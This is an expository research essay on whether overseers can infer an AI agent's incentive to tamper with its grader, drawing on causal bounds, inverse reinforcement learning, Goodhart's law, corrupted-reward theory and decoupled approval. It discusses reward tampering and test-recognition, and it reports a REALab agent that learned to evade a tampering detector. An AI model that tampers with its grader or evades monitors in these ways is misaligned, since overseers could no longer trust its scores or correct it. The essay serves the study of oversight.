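Whether a wide range is useful depends on the decision. Critics of bounds object that it is useless, since overseers have to act and cannot learn what is true from a range. Suppose, however, that checking a tampered pass by hand means a loss of 1 unit and accepting an undeserved one means a loss of 5. If the probability that a tampered pass is undeserved is between 0.44 and 0.56, a check prevents an average loss of between 2.2 and 2.8 units, so overseers should check every tampered pass. A more exact figure would not change that. If accepting an undeserved pass means a loss of only 2 units, a check prevents an average loss of between 0.9 and 1.1, and the range does not show whether checking is worthwhile. Overseers then know that a better estimate could change their decision, but also that choosing wrongly would add little to their average loss.

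Ranges can also be surprisingly narrow. Tian and Pearl describe a lawsuit over a drug, with invented figures. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, against 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Deaths among those who avoid it come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. The trial shows that the same number would die if nobody took the drug, so nobody who chose it would have died without it, and the drug killed every user who died. This conclusion requires both sets of figures, and from the trial alone the drug seems nearly harmless. The same reasoning would apply to the coding agent if only 30 in 100 episodes passed under the block, since every tampered pass would then have been a fail without tampering.

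*Epsilon-Identifiability of Causal Quantities* (2023) lists conditions that guarantee a narrow range. One of them applies to very hard tasks. If honest work passes at most 2% of the time and tampering passes 60% of the time, then in 58% to 60% of episodes the agent would pass by tampering but fail by working honestly, regardless of hidden factors.

The objection is stronger when tampering is rare, because the formulas treat every measured rate as exact. With 1,000 blocked episodes, the pass rate under the block has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The formula divides this by the share of episodes that are tampered passes, 0.36, so each end of the range could be off by almost 9 points. If that share were only 0.36%, overseers would need about ten million blocked episodes for the same precision. They would do better to have the block act when the agent attempts to tamper, and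 count the results of those episodes directly.

It also applies when an agent acts over many steps. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, concede that without further assumptions the range for each step tends to be loose or to run from 0 to 1, and that this gets worse with each step. They also assume that an outcome changes under a different action only if that action makes some other outcome relatively more likely, and that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual. Overseers would have to defend both assumptions, much as they would monotonicity.

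With these assumptions, Lally and colleagues search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every model that fits the data, while allowing for sampling error. Overseers could use such a search after a long episode that went wrong to find which of the agent's actions they would have had to prevent.

The range for the coding agent's grader, 0 to 50 points, includes zero, so overseers cannot tell from it whether an honest agent has any incentive to tamper. They do know that such an agent could gain at most 50 points, and they can plan for that gain when deciding how much to spend on isolating the grader. This maximum holds only for the tasks and grader they tested, and an agent's behavior in a new environment may depend on aims that overseers cannot infer from these data.

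## Fourth view: behaviour alone leaves the question open

Overseers who know an agent's goal, and know that it always takes the action it expects to serve that goal best, may still be unable to predict whether it will tamper in a new environment. Its choice depends on what it believes tampering would achieve there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer about such beliefs. Overseers who calculate ranges are uncertain about how the world works, but an observer who wants to predict an agent has to allow for every way the agent might *think* it works.

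### What an observer can exclude

The assumptions favour the observer. The agent behaves as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The observer sees the agent's information, its decisions and their results, including the utility. The observer also has enough data to know exactly how often each decision leads to each result. Finally, the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. This is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error.

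In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell the types apart.

| Type | Blood pressure at the target level | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the target level. Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who were already at the target. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, which puts treatment 1 ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. For the other 60%, the AI has no experience of either treatment at the new blood pressure. It might believe that treatment 0 would cure all of them and treatment 1 none, which would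 put treatment 0 ahead by 40 points overall. Or it might believe the reverse, which would put treatment 1 ahead by 80.

Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* as the difference in expected utility between two decisions, as the agent sees it. In the worst case, the gap is −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even with unlimited data on an AI that makes no mistakes.

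Their first theorem gives the general condition. Suppose an intervention sets Z to the value z, and the agent sees the context c. The observer can exclude a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

$$\frac{a\,m}{a+r} > \frac{a^* m^* + r^*}{a^* + r^*}$$

For decision d, a is the share of observed cases in which Z already had the value z and the agent saw c, and m is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of cases in which Z had some other value is r. The starred letters are the same quantities for d*. The left-hand side is the lowest utility a grounded agent could expect from d, and the right-hand side is the highest it could expect from d*, given that it could believe anything about how the cases counted in r would turn out after the intervention. When no d satisfies the inequality, there are always two models that fit everything the observer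 has seen but lead the agent to different decisions.

### A writable grader

Bellot and colleagues do not discuss graders, so what follows is an application of their theorem and not one of their own examples. Let z mean that the coding agent is able to write to its grader's files. Overseers have watched the agent in an environment where this is sometimes so, and want to know whether it would tamper if it were always so. The agent sees nothing else beforehand, and each episode ends in a pass or a fail. The theorem then reduces to a short condition. Overseers can exclude tampering only if

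$$P_{\text{honest}}(z, \text{pass}) + P_{\text{tamper}}(z, \text{fail}) > 1$$

The first term is the share of honest episodes in which the grader is writable and the work passes. The second is the share of tampering episodes in which the grader is writable and the agent fails. Neither can exceed the share of episodes with a writable grader. If that share is the same under both actions and is one half or less, overseers cannot exclude tampering, no matter how often it fails.

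Even above one half, honest work needs a lead over tampering. In the table, the lead is the pass rate of honest work minus that of tampering, counting only episodes where the grader is writable.

| Episodes with a writable grader | Lead that honest work needs |
|---|---|
| 50% or fewer | No lead is large enough |
| 60% | More than 67 points |
| 80% | More than 25 points |
| 95% | More than 5 points |

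Overseers cannot just extrapolate from the episodes they have, because projects with a writable grader may differ from others in other ways. Perhaps only old projects have careless file permissions, and old projects also have easy tests. An agent might believe that honest work succeeds on those projects because the tests are easy, and that it would do much worse elsewhere. The condition is a particular problem for overseers who lock the grader during testing, which is otherwise a sensible precaution. They never see z, so their observations of the agent put no limit on what it might do once the grader is writable.

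Overseers can be sure that the agent *will* tamper if the same sum, with the actions exchanged, exceeds 1. In the version where 60% of tampering attempts pass and honest work passes half the time, the sum is 1.1 times the share of episodes with a writable grader, so it exceeds 1 when that share is above about 91%.

Real agents fit these assumptions less closely. Bellot and colleagues find that if the medical AI's probability for any event may be off by up to 0.1, the worst-case gaps widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent ignores differences in utility below some threshold, the sum for the grader must exceed 1 by more than that threshold.

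### Unknown changes, unfairness and harm

In the cases so far, the observer knows exactly what has changed. Suppose instead that overseers tell the coding agent that a new server has different file permissions from those it is used to, but nobody knows how the agent will interpret this. The third theorem of Bellot and colleagues shows that the worst-case gap in such cases is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the observer has seen before, so behaviour gives no information.

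Partial knowledge of the change can help. If the medical AI moves to an older population, and both it and the observer know that the share of patients with the target blood pressure is now 90% instead of 40%, the worst-case gaps for patients at that level are −0.55 and −1. The first improves on −1, but the observer still cannot rule out either treatment.

Even when the environment stays the same, an observer cannot identify some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if its utility would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Suppose 70% of the borrowers from one group repay their loans. A lending agent might believe that all the borrowers in this group would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, or that none would, so the gap it perceives between the two repayment rates could be anywhere from −0.7 to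 0.3. The fifth theorem shows that this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude that an agent sees its decisions as unfair, or that it sees them as nearly fair.

The theorem assumes that the observer has watched the agent in only one environment. Overseers can create a second by setting the grader's state, whereas nobody can assign a borrower's group at random. Suppose that the grader is faulty in 20% of honest episodes and passes all of that 20%, and that 84% of episodes pass when overseers make it faulty in every one. The other 80% of episodes, in which the grader would have been sound, must then supply the remaining 64 percentage points, so they pass at a rate of 80%. An agent grounded in both environments must match that rate, which shrinks the range to a single number.

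Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can put limits on perceived *harm*, which they define as the average loss of utility in cases where a default decision would have done better. However, the formula they print for a utility of 0 or 1 does not fit this definition. It bounds how often both decisions would succeed, and it would assign the maximum harm to a choice between two decisions that never fail. Applying the Fréchet inequality to the definition instead gives

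$$\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[Y_{d_0}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_d]\} \le \text{harm} \le \min\{\mathbb{E}[Y_{d_0}],\ 1-\mathbb{E}[Y_d]\}$$

where $Y_d$ is the utility under decision d and $d_0$ is the default. For the coding agent in models A and B, where both actions pass half the time, the harm of tampering compared with honest work is between 0 and 0.5. Model A is at the bottom of the range, since edits succeed exactly where honest work would have passed, and model B is at the top. So overseers who cannot tell which model is true also cannot tell which one the agent believes.

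### When the agent may want something else

All of this supposes that the agent pursues the utility that the observer sees. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI with its own idea of health. Suppose the observer knows only that when a patient is healthy by the official measure, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. The worst-case gaps become

$$0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82$$

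for treatments 1 and 0. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, both gaps are −1.

The formula implies that a gap of this form can never be above zero, because the assumption about healthy patients allows the AI to regard every officially sick patient as healthy. With a similar assumption about a coding agent, the bounds would not exclude tampering even if the grader had been writable in every episode. To exclude it, overseers would also have to assume that a fail usually counts as a failure by the agent's own standard, which is false of an agent that wants an altered grader for its own sake.

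These bounds use only the results of each action, not which action the agent chooses. The choice is evidence about the agent's aim if that aim is hidden, but it adds nothing if the agent maximises observed reward, because the observer could then have calculated the choice from the results. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, uses this evidence.

It needs an assumption about how good the agent is at getting what it wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. A coding agent that always works honestly could be any of these:

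- an agent that wants honest work and is good at getting what it wants
- an agent that wants an altered grader and reliably does the opposite of what would get it one
- an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

The first two explanations can predict the same behaviour in every environment, so further experiments may not separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its description. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The fixed rule is among the simplest explanations because it consists of little more than the behaviour itself. Program length depends on the programming language, which makes part of this argument informal. Armstrong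 and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply.

The original argument concerned human preferences, and nobody designed the human planner. But overseers of an AI system know how they trained it, and training that rewards success is unlikely to produce an agent that systematically defeats its own aims. The fixed rule is a more plausible alternative explanation, since trained models can act from habit.

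Even if overseers assume that the agent plans well, its behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many observations. Most kinds of data are enough to identify the best behaviour in the environment the overseers observed, but the remaining ambiguity can be crucial in a different environment.

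Suppose that an attempted edit alters the grader half the time, and that an agent's choices show that it values an attempt at 0 on average. One such agent may value an altered grader at +1 and a failed edit at −1, while another values them at −10 and +10. The two behave alike as long as half of all attempts succeed. If every attempt succeeds on a new server, the first agent values an attempt at +1 and the second at −10. If the grader was locked during the tests, the value of a successful edit could be anything, because no attempt succeeded. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the reward the agent expects from that action can take any value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself, as they would for an agent that aims to alter its grader.

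Their remedy is to combine data from several environments. If overseers also learned how the agent values an attempt when 80% of edits succeed, they would have two equations for the two unknown values and could solve them. But if the agent always chooses optimally, its choices show only which action is best. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy choices can be more informative if the agent errs more often when the difference in value is small and overseers know the exact pattern of its errors.

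*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the argument from rewards to alignment in general. It proves that a test cannot distinguish two hypotheses about an agent if they predict the same behaviour in every interaction the test covers and different behaviour elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost at once, because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. The result's practical importance depends on how plausible such a pair is, and it is more plausible if the agent can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can reveal violations and does not present the result as a universal impossibility.

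*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that finite observations cannot in general certify an agent for open-ended use, but allows that narrower problems may be solvable. Whether an agent gains by altering a particular grader is a much narrower problem than whether it is aligned.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs cannot avoid substantial errors when the number of tests, multiplied by the share of test cases that would trigger the bad behaviour, is around 1 or less. This holds even if they choose each test based on earlier results. For example, if one case in 100,000 is a trigger, 100,000 random tests still have a 37% chance of missing every trigger. Evaluators who can read the relevant information from a model's internals are not subject to this limit.

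### What more settings reveal

The pessimistic results mostly concern an agent that the observer has watched in only one environment. The second theorem of Bellot and colleagues shows that the bounds get tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments. Suppose overseers worry about episodes in which the grader is writable and no monitor is running. The grader is writable in 80% of episodes and the monitor is independently off in half, so both conditions hold in 40%, which is too few to exclude tampering. If the overseers also train the agent in an environment where the monitor is always off, both conditions hold in 80% of episodes there. If honest work then passes 60% of the time under those conditions and tampering passes 20%, the lead of 40 points exceeds the 25 required, and the overseers can exclude tampering.

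Structural assumptions also help here, but only if the agent shares them. If no hidden common cause linked blood pressure to recovery, and the medical AI knew this, it would expect treatment 1 to cure everyone who took the second drug and treatment 0 to cure half, so the observer could exclude treatment 0. Overseers can create this situation for a grader by flipping a coin to decide whether the grader is writable and making sure the agent knows about the coin.

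A stronger reply is that an observer can infer an agent's beliefs if the agent copes well with enough changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that knows which change has occurred and chooses optimally after every change in a large family. The paper proves that, for almost all decision problems, an observer who knows the agent's utility can use its choices to reconstruct the causal diagram and all the probabilities that bear on that utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

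An example from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, shows how this works. An agent tries to guess Y, which is 0 or 1, and the observer wants to know whether another variable X influences Y. When the observer sets X to 0, the agent guesses 0. The observer then announces a lottery that sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y directly to 1. As q falls, the agent switches its guess to 1 at q = 5/7. At that point both guesses must be equally good, so

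$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times P(Y=0 \mid X=0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the probability is 0.7. The same procedure with X set to 1 gives 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so X influences Y, and the observer has learned this from guesses alone.

Richens and Everitt's result covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment, which excludes tampering. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to tasks where it does. But the algorithm in their shorter paper does not recover how the decision affects the variables directly downstream of it, and for the coding agent, the grader's state is one of those variables.

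In a simple case, overseers can get the missing information by running a lottery. They tell the agent that its grade will come with probability q from the original grader, in whatever state the agent leaves it, and otherwise from a clean copy, where tampering always fails. Honest work passes half the time with either grader. If the agent switches from honest work to tampering when q rises above 5/6, it must expect tampering to succeed 60% of the time when the original grader is used.

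Overseers could not tell from any such lottery whether the agent believes model A or model B, because the two models agree on every experiment of this kind. The theorem of Richens and Everitt avoids this problem by requiring that the changes cover every common cause, including hidden ones. If overseers could fix the hidden factor so that edits succeed, and told the agent they had done so, honest work would still pass in model A but always fail in model B. An agent that believed model B would then tamper, while one that believed model A would have no preference.

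Overseers can also vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer an agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first move shows which it has the better chance of achieving. Many such choices together reveal the probability P that an action leads to a given next state. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error is no more than

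$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This is about 0.10 for an optimal agent with 50-step goals and an even chance. The method recovered an accurate model on average in tests on a random environment with 20 states, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The method is weaker for rare events, which may be the ones that matter most for tampering. If an edit succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the bound for the same agent is about 0.006, six times the probability, so overseers could not tell an agent that has discovered the weakness from one that thinks the grader is secure. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can learn nothing about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

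Later work adds conditions. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), the method may return a model that makes an agent's behaviour look sensible but does not match the real dynamics if the agent is not competent in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, but notes that it can fail if the agent's goals concern its observations instead of the real state of the world. This exception is worrying because an agent that tampers with its inputs may have such goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem and notes that Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses unlimited exact queries.

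All these methods also take the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues observe that if you know two of three things (an agent's goal, its behaviour and how its environment works), you can try to infer the third. Their own method uses the goal and behaviour to infer how the environment works, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the other two. The formal tampering incentive is defined with observed reward as the goal. But to predict what a trained agent will do, overseers have to infer both its goal and its beliefs, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that goes on working honestly after its grader becomes writable may want reward but underestimate its chances of altering the grader, or it may know those chances exactly and not want reward.

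## First dispute: whether overseers can measure the outcome they care about

Overseers can find out whether training makes an agent's work better or worse without knowing what the agent wants or believes. They could train some copies of the coding agent to pass its tests, leave other copies as they were, assign projects to both groups at random, and count how often the finished code does what its users need. If training raises the pass rate but lowers the share of code that meets users' needs, that is proxy breakdown. An ordinary experiment can show this because the overseers only need to compare averages between two groups of episodes, which involves no nested counterfactual.

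Karwowski, Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated environments for which they had generated both a true reward and an imperfect proxy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

Outside a simulation, overseers often use a proxy because they cannot measure the true outcome. The payoff test for tampering avoids this difficulty, since overseers can log an agent's reward and inspect its grader. But a flaw in the code may take years to show, and nobody may be able to judge the results of some work. The dispute is about how much overseers can learn in such cases from the proxy, from other evaluators, or from a few careful checks.

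### A proxy that improves while the goal gets worse

Medical researchers face the same problem. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting for survival data takes too long. Tumour size is then a *surrogate endpoint*, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Surrogates can mislead badly. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites a report that the drug Tambocor suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed over 50,000 people.

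Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) described the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse on average. In the coding agent's case, suppose that 30% of projects have faulty tests, which only wrong code can pass. Before training, the agent writes correct code for these projects and fails the tests. Training teaches it to match the tests, so it passes them with code that doesn't work. The other 70% of projects have sound tests but are too hard for the agent, which fails the tests both before and after training.

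| Projects | Share | Before training | After training | Code that fails the tests | Code that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | 30% | fails | passes | works | does not work |
| Sound tests, too hard | 70% | fails | fails | does not work | works |

Training raises the pass rate from 0 to 30%, an effect of +0.3 on the proxy. Overseers could measure the proxy's effect on the goal by supplying each project with either code that passes or code that fails. The passing code would work in 70% of projects and the failing code in 30%, an effect of +0.4. But training lowers the share of working code from 30% to 0, an effect of −0.3 on the goal.

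Multiplying the first two effects would predict a gain of 0.12. Yin and colleagues note that for a proxy like this one the multiplication is correct when no hidden factor affects both the proxy and the goal. Here, whether the tests are faulty affects both. Overseers cannot remove this factor by randomising which copies of the agent they train, because it determines which projects respond to the training. If they know the results before training, the pass rate after it and the effect of passing, they can conclude only that training changes the share of working code by between −0.3 and +0.3. The gain would be 0.3 if passing helped in every project that training affects.

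This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and it is hard to rule out. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such failures by cause and use the term *causal Goodhart* for cases where a proxy is correlated with the goal but acting on the proxy doesn't bring the goal about. Good programmers may write longer comments, for example, but making an agent write longer comments would not improve its code. An experiment showing that a higher proxy does improve the goal would not be enough to rule out the problem. In the earlier coding example, overseers would get that result and training would still do harm, because it raises the proxy on projects where a higher proxy doesn't help.

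### Conditions that exclude the paradox

The paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Statisticians call such a surrogate a *strong surrogate*, and the pass rate in the example is one.

Chen, Geng and Jia gave sufficient conditions, but these concern the hidden factor, and Yin and colleagues object that nobody can test them. VanderWeele (2013) gave a more general version, which Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) restate in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*. It requires that, at every level of the hidden factor, the treatment does not make high values of the surrogate less likely, and neither the treatment nor a higher surrogate lowers the expected outcome. The coding example violates the requirement that a higher surrogate not lower the expected outcome, because passing faulty tests makes the outcome worse. Overseers could refute this condition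 by finding a recorded group of projects in which raising the proxy does harm on average, but they could not confirm it, because a group that shows no average harm may still contain some projects with faulty tests.

The criterion in Wu, He and Geng (2011) uses only observable averages. It requires that the average outcome never fall as the surrogate rises, with or without the treatment, and that the treated do at least as well on average as the untreated at each level of the surrogate. Testing this requires a study that measures the outcome in both groups, and such a study already shows whether the treatment works. The criterion is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the surrogate in later studies.

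Yin and colleagues need the outcome only for the untreated group. They take it from an earlier study, together with the size of the surrogate's effect on the outcome (γ), and the new trial has to measure only the surrogate. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, each with values 0 and 1. For a strong surrogate, the paradox cannot occur if

$$\gamma > \min\begin{cases}2P(Y{=}1,S{=}1\mid T{=}0)+P(Y{=}0,S{=}0\mid T{=}0)\\ P(S{=}0\mid T{=}1)+P(Y{=}1,S{=}1\mid T{=}0)\end{cases}$$

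In the coding example both lines equal 0.7, and γ is only 0.4. No criterion could do better with the same data, because whenever this one fails, some model with the paradox fits the data equally well.

Overseers can check the inequality, but it is hard to satisfy. Yin and colleagues applied it to blood pressure as a surrogate for ten-year survival in patients with diabetes. The inequality required the effect of normal blood pressure on survival to exceed 0.688, but they estimated it at 0.0135. The check also assumes, without testing, that the surrogate is a strong one. Training a coding agent on its tests could easily violate this assumption by changing the security or readability of its code without changing whether it passes. A second version of the criterion drops the assumption, but it raises the threshold in the blood pressure example to 0.927. It also uses the surrogate's effect among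 the *treated*, so overseers would need to know how passing the tests affects the goal after training, which they had hoped to avoid measuring.

Recent methods try to limit the damage from a bad surrogate. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a trial that measured both surrogate and outcome to study how well a patient's change in the surrogate predicts the same patient's change in the outcome. This depends on how each patient's results with treatment relate to their results without it, which randomisation doesn't reveal. They therefore consider a set of possible dependences and choose the way to use the surrogate that performs best in the worst case. When the data are compatible with a harmful relationship, the method gives the surrogate little or no weight. Analysts can't test whether the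 set they chose contains the true dependence. If they apply the result to a new population whose outcomes they haven't measured, they must also assume that the relationship holds there.

Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, instead use several trials that measured the true outcome. They check how closely the treatment's effect on the surrogate matched its effect on the outcome in each trial, and calculate how far apart the two effects are likely to be in a new trial. Overseers could do the same with past training runs whose real results they eventually learned. This test is practical and more convincing than a single study, but it assumes that the next run will resemble the earlier ones, and a more capable agent may find new ways to score well on the surrogate without improving the true outcome.

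### How large the errors get

Mathematical accounts of Goodhart's law study a different failure, in which overseers choose whatever scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it, and examine the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, this correlation goes to zero as the choice gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the correlation becomes negative and choosing more strictly makes the results worse.

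For such thick tails, they suggest a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, one should be no more selective than taking about the top 49% of options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A test suite that looks excellent on ordinary code could therefore be a poor guide for picking the best of a thousand attempts.

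Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. In the normal case, provided that the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising as the proxy does, even though the correlation between them vanishes. They call this benign. In their other case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum in proportion to

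$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where m is the score an option must exceed, η is the smallest possible error, and a larger b means a *thinner* tail. At a threshold of ten times η, this factor is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. Here the thinner tail does more harm, the reverse of what one would expect from the earlier paper, so overseers need to know how the error depends on the goal as well as how large it gets.

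Overseers can observe the tail of the proxy, but to learn the tail of the error they would have to measure the goal for the options with extreme scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that neither the goal nor the error is accessible in real settings, and suggest combining several proxies. A tail condition also would not have given any warning in the example with faulty tests, because each project there either passes or fails, so there are no extreme scores.

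### When the agent can corrupt the measurement

The faulty tests in that example correctly recorded whether the code passed, but a tampering agent can also falsify the record. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this by giving each state of the world a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

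Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that no agent can learn the true reward without some assumption about the corruption. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking cakes. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.8, with a sensor that reports 1 minus the true reward. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in these two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. A policy's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

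Assuming that only a few states are corrupt isn't enough to solve the problem. Even in environments that are otherwise easy, an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward can suffer almost the greatest possible regret. For example, a robot whose reward sensor gives a false reading in the shower learns about the shower's reward only while standing there, so nothing ever contradicts that reading.

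The situation improves if the robot can learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. Let q be the largest number of states that may be corrupt, apart from any that designers know to be safe. The agent can recover all the true rewards if it can reach every state and if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

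- it can observe that state's reward from a safe state
- it can observe that state's reward from more than 2q different states.

In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt, at least three of five reports are correct, and correct reports always agree. For the coding agent, overseers might have five separately run servers grade the same work.

The agent cannot establish either condition from its own observations. Reports that are all wrong in the same way look just like reports that are all correct. For example, five servers running the same faulty tests would agree that wrong code was correct. The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where a report comes from and not on what it is about. Everitt and colleagues find this assumption natural for faulty sensors but expect mistaken human evaluations to need different assumptions.

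An agent without decoupled feedback can limit its losses by choosing at random among many states with high observed reward instead of picking the highest. This gives up some reward but makes the agent less likely to end up in a state where the observed reward is corrupt. In an easy environment where at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, it keeps average regret at or below about 0.06 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1.

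### Decoupled approval in practice

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to neural network training. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer. Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score comes back. In ordinary training, tampering scores 5 and honest work scores 1. With separate draws, the chance of the extra 5 points is the same whichever action the agent asks about, so honest work still scores 1 point higher on average.

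They tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The table shows results for the main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
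| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval did as well on tampering as training on the true reward, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval alone. Supervisors already consider later consequences when they approve an action, so the agent learns to maximise approval one step at a time and has no reason to set up future chances to tamper. A Q-learning version tampered more, in 12% of episodes with decoupling and 26% without.

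The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the score specifically for questions about itself, as when an agent edits its grader to approve of editing the grader. The supervisor in their experiment was a network trained on the true rewards. The experiment therefore shows how to protect a good supervisor's judgement, but overseers who can't measure the true outcome may not have a good supervisor.

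Any check used in training can become another proxy that breaks down, as the tampering detector did. When Uesato and colleagues first tried the detector on an agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### What a protected audit can do

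Overseers who can't measure the true outcome in every episode may be able to measure it in a few. They could pick finished projects at random and have experts examine the code thoroughly, using tools and records the agent can't access. Such an audit corresponds to a safe state in the theorem on decoupled feedback, where one trustworthy report is more useful than any number of possibly corrupt ones.

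A small audit can settle a question that no amount of proxy data can. In the example with faulty tests, overseers might audit 100 projects from before training and 100 from after. They would find about 30 working programs in the first group, give or take 9, and none in the second, which is enough to show that training did harm. With a million test results instead, they could conclude only that the effect was between −0.3 and +0.3.

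Smaller effects take more audits to detect. If about half of all code works, 1,000 audits in each group leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference. If training causes a disastrous failure in one project in 1,000, overseers need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of seeing one. They can reduce the work by auditing the highest-scoring projects more often, because extreme errors are likely to be concentrated there. For this to work, every project needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, and overseers need to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

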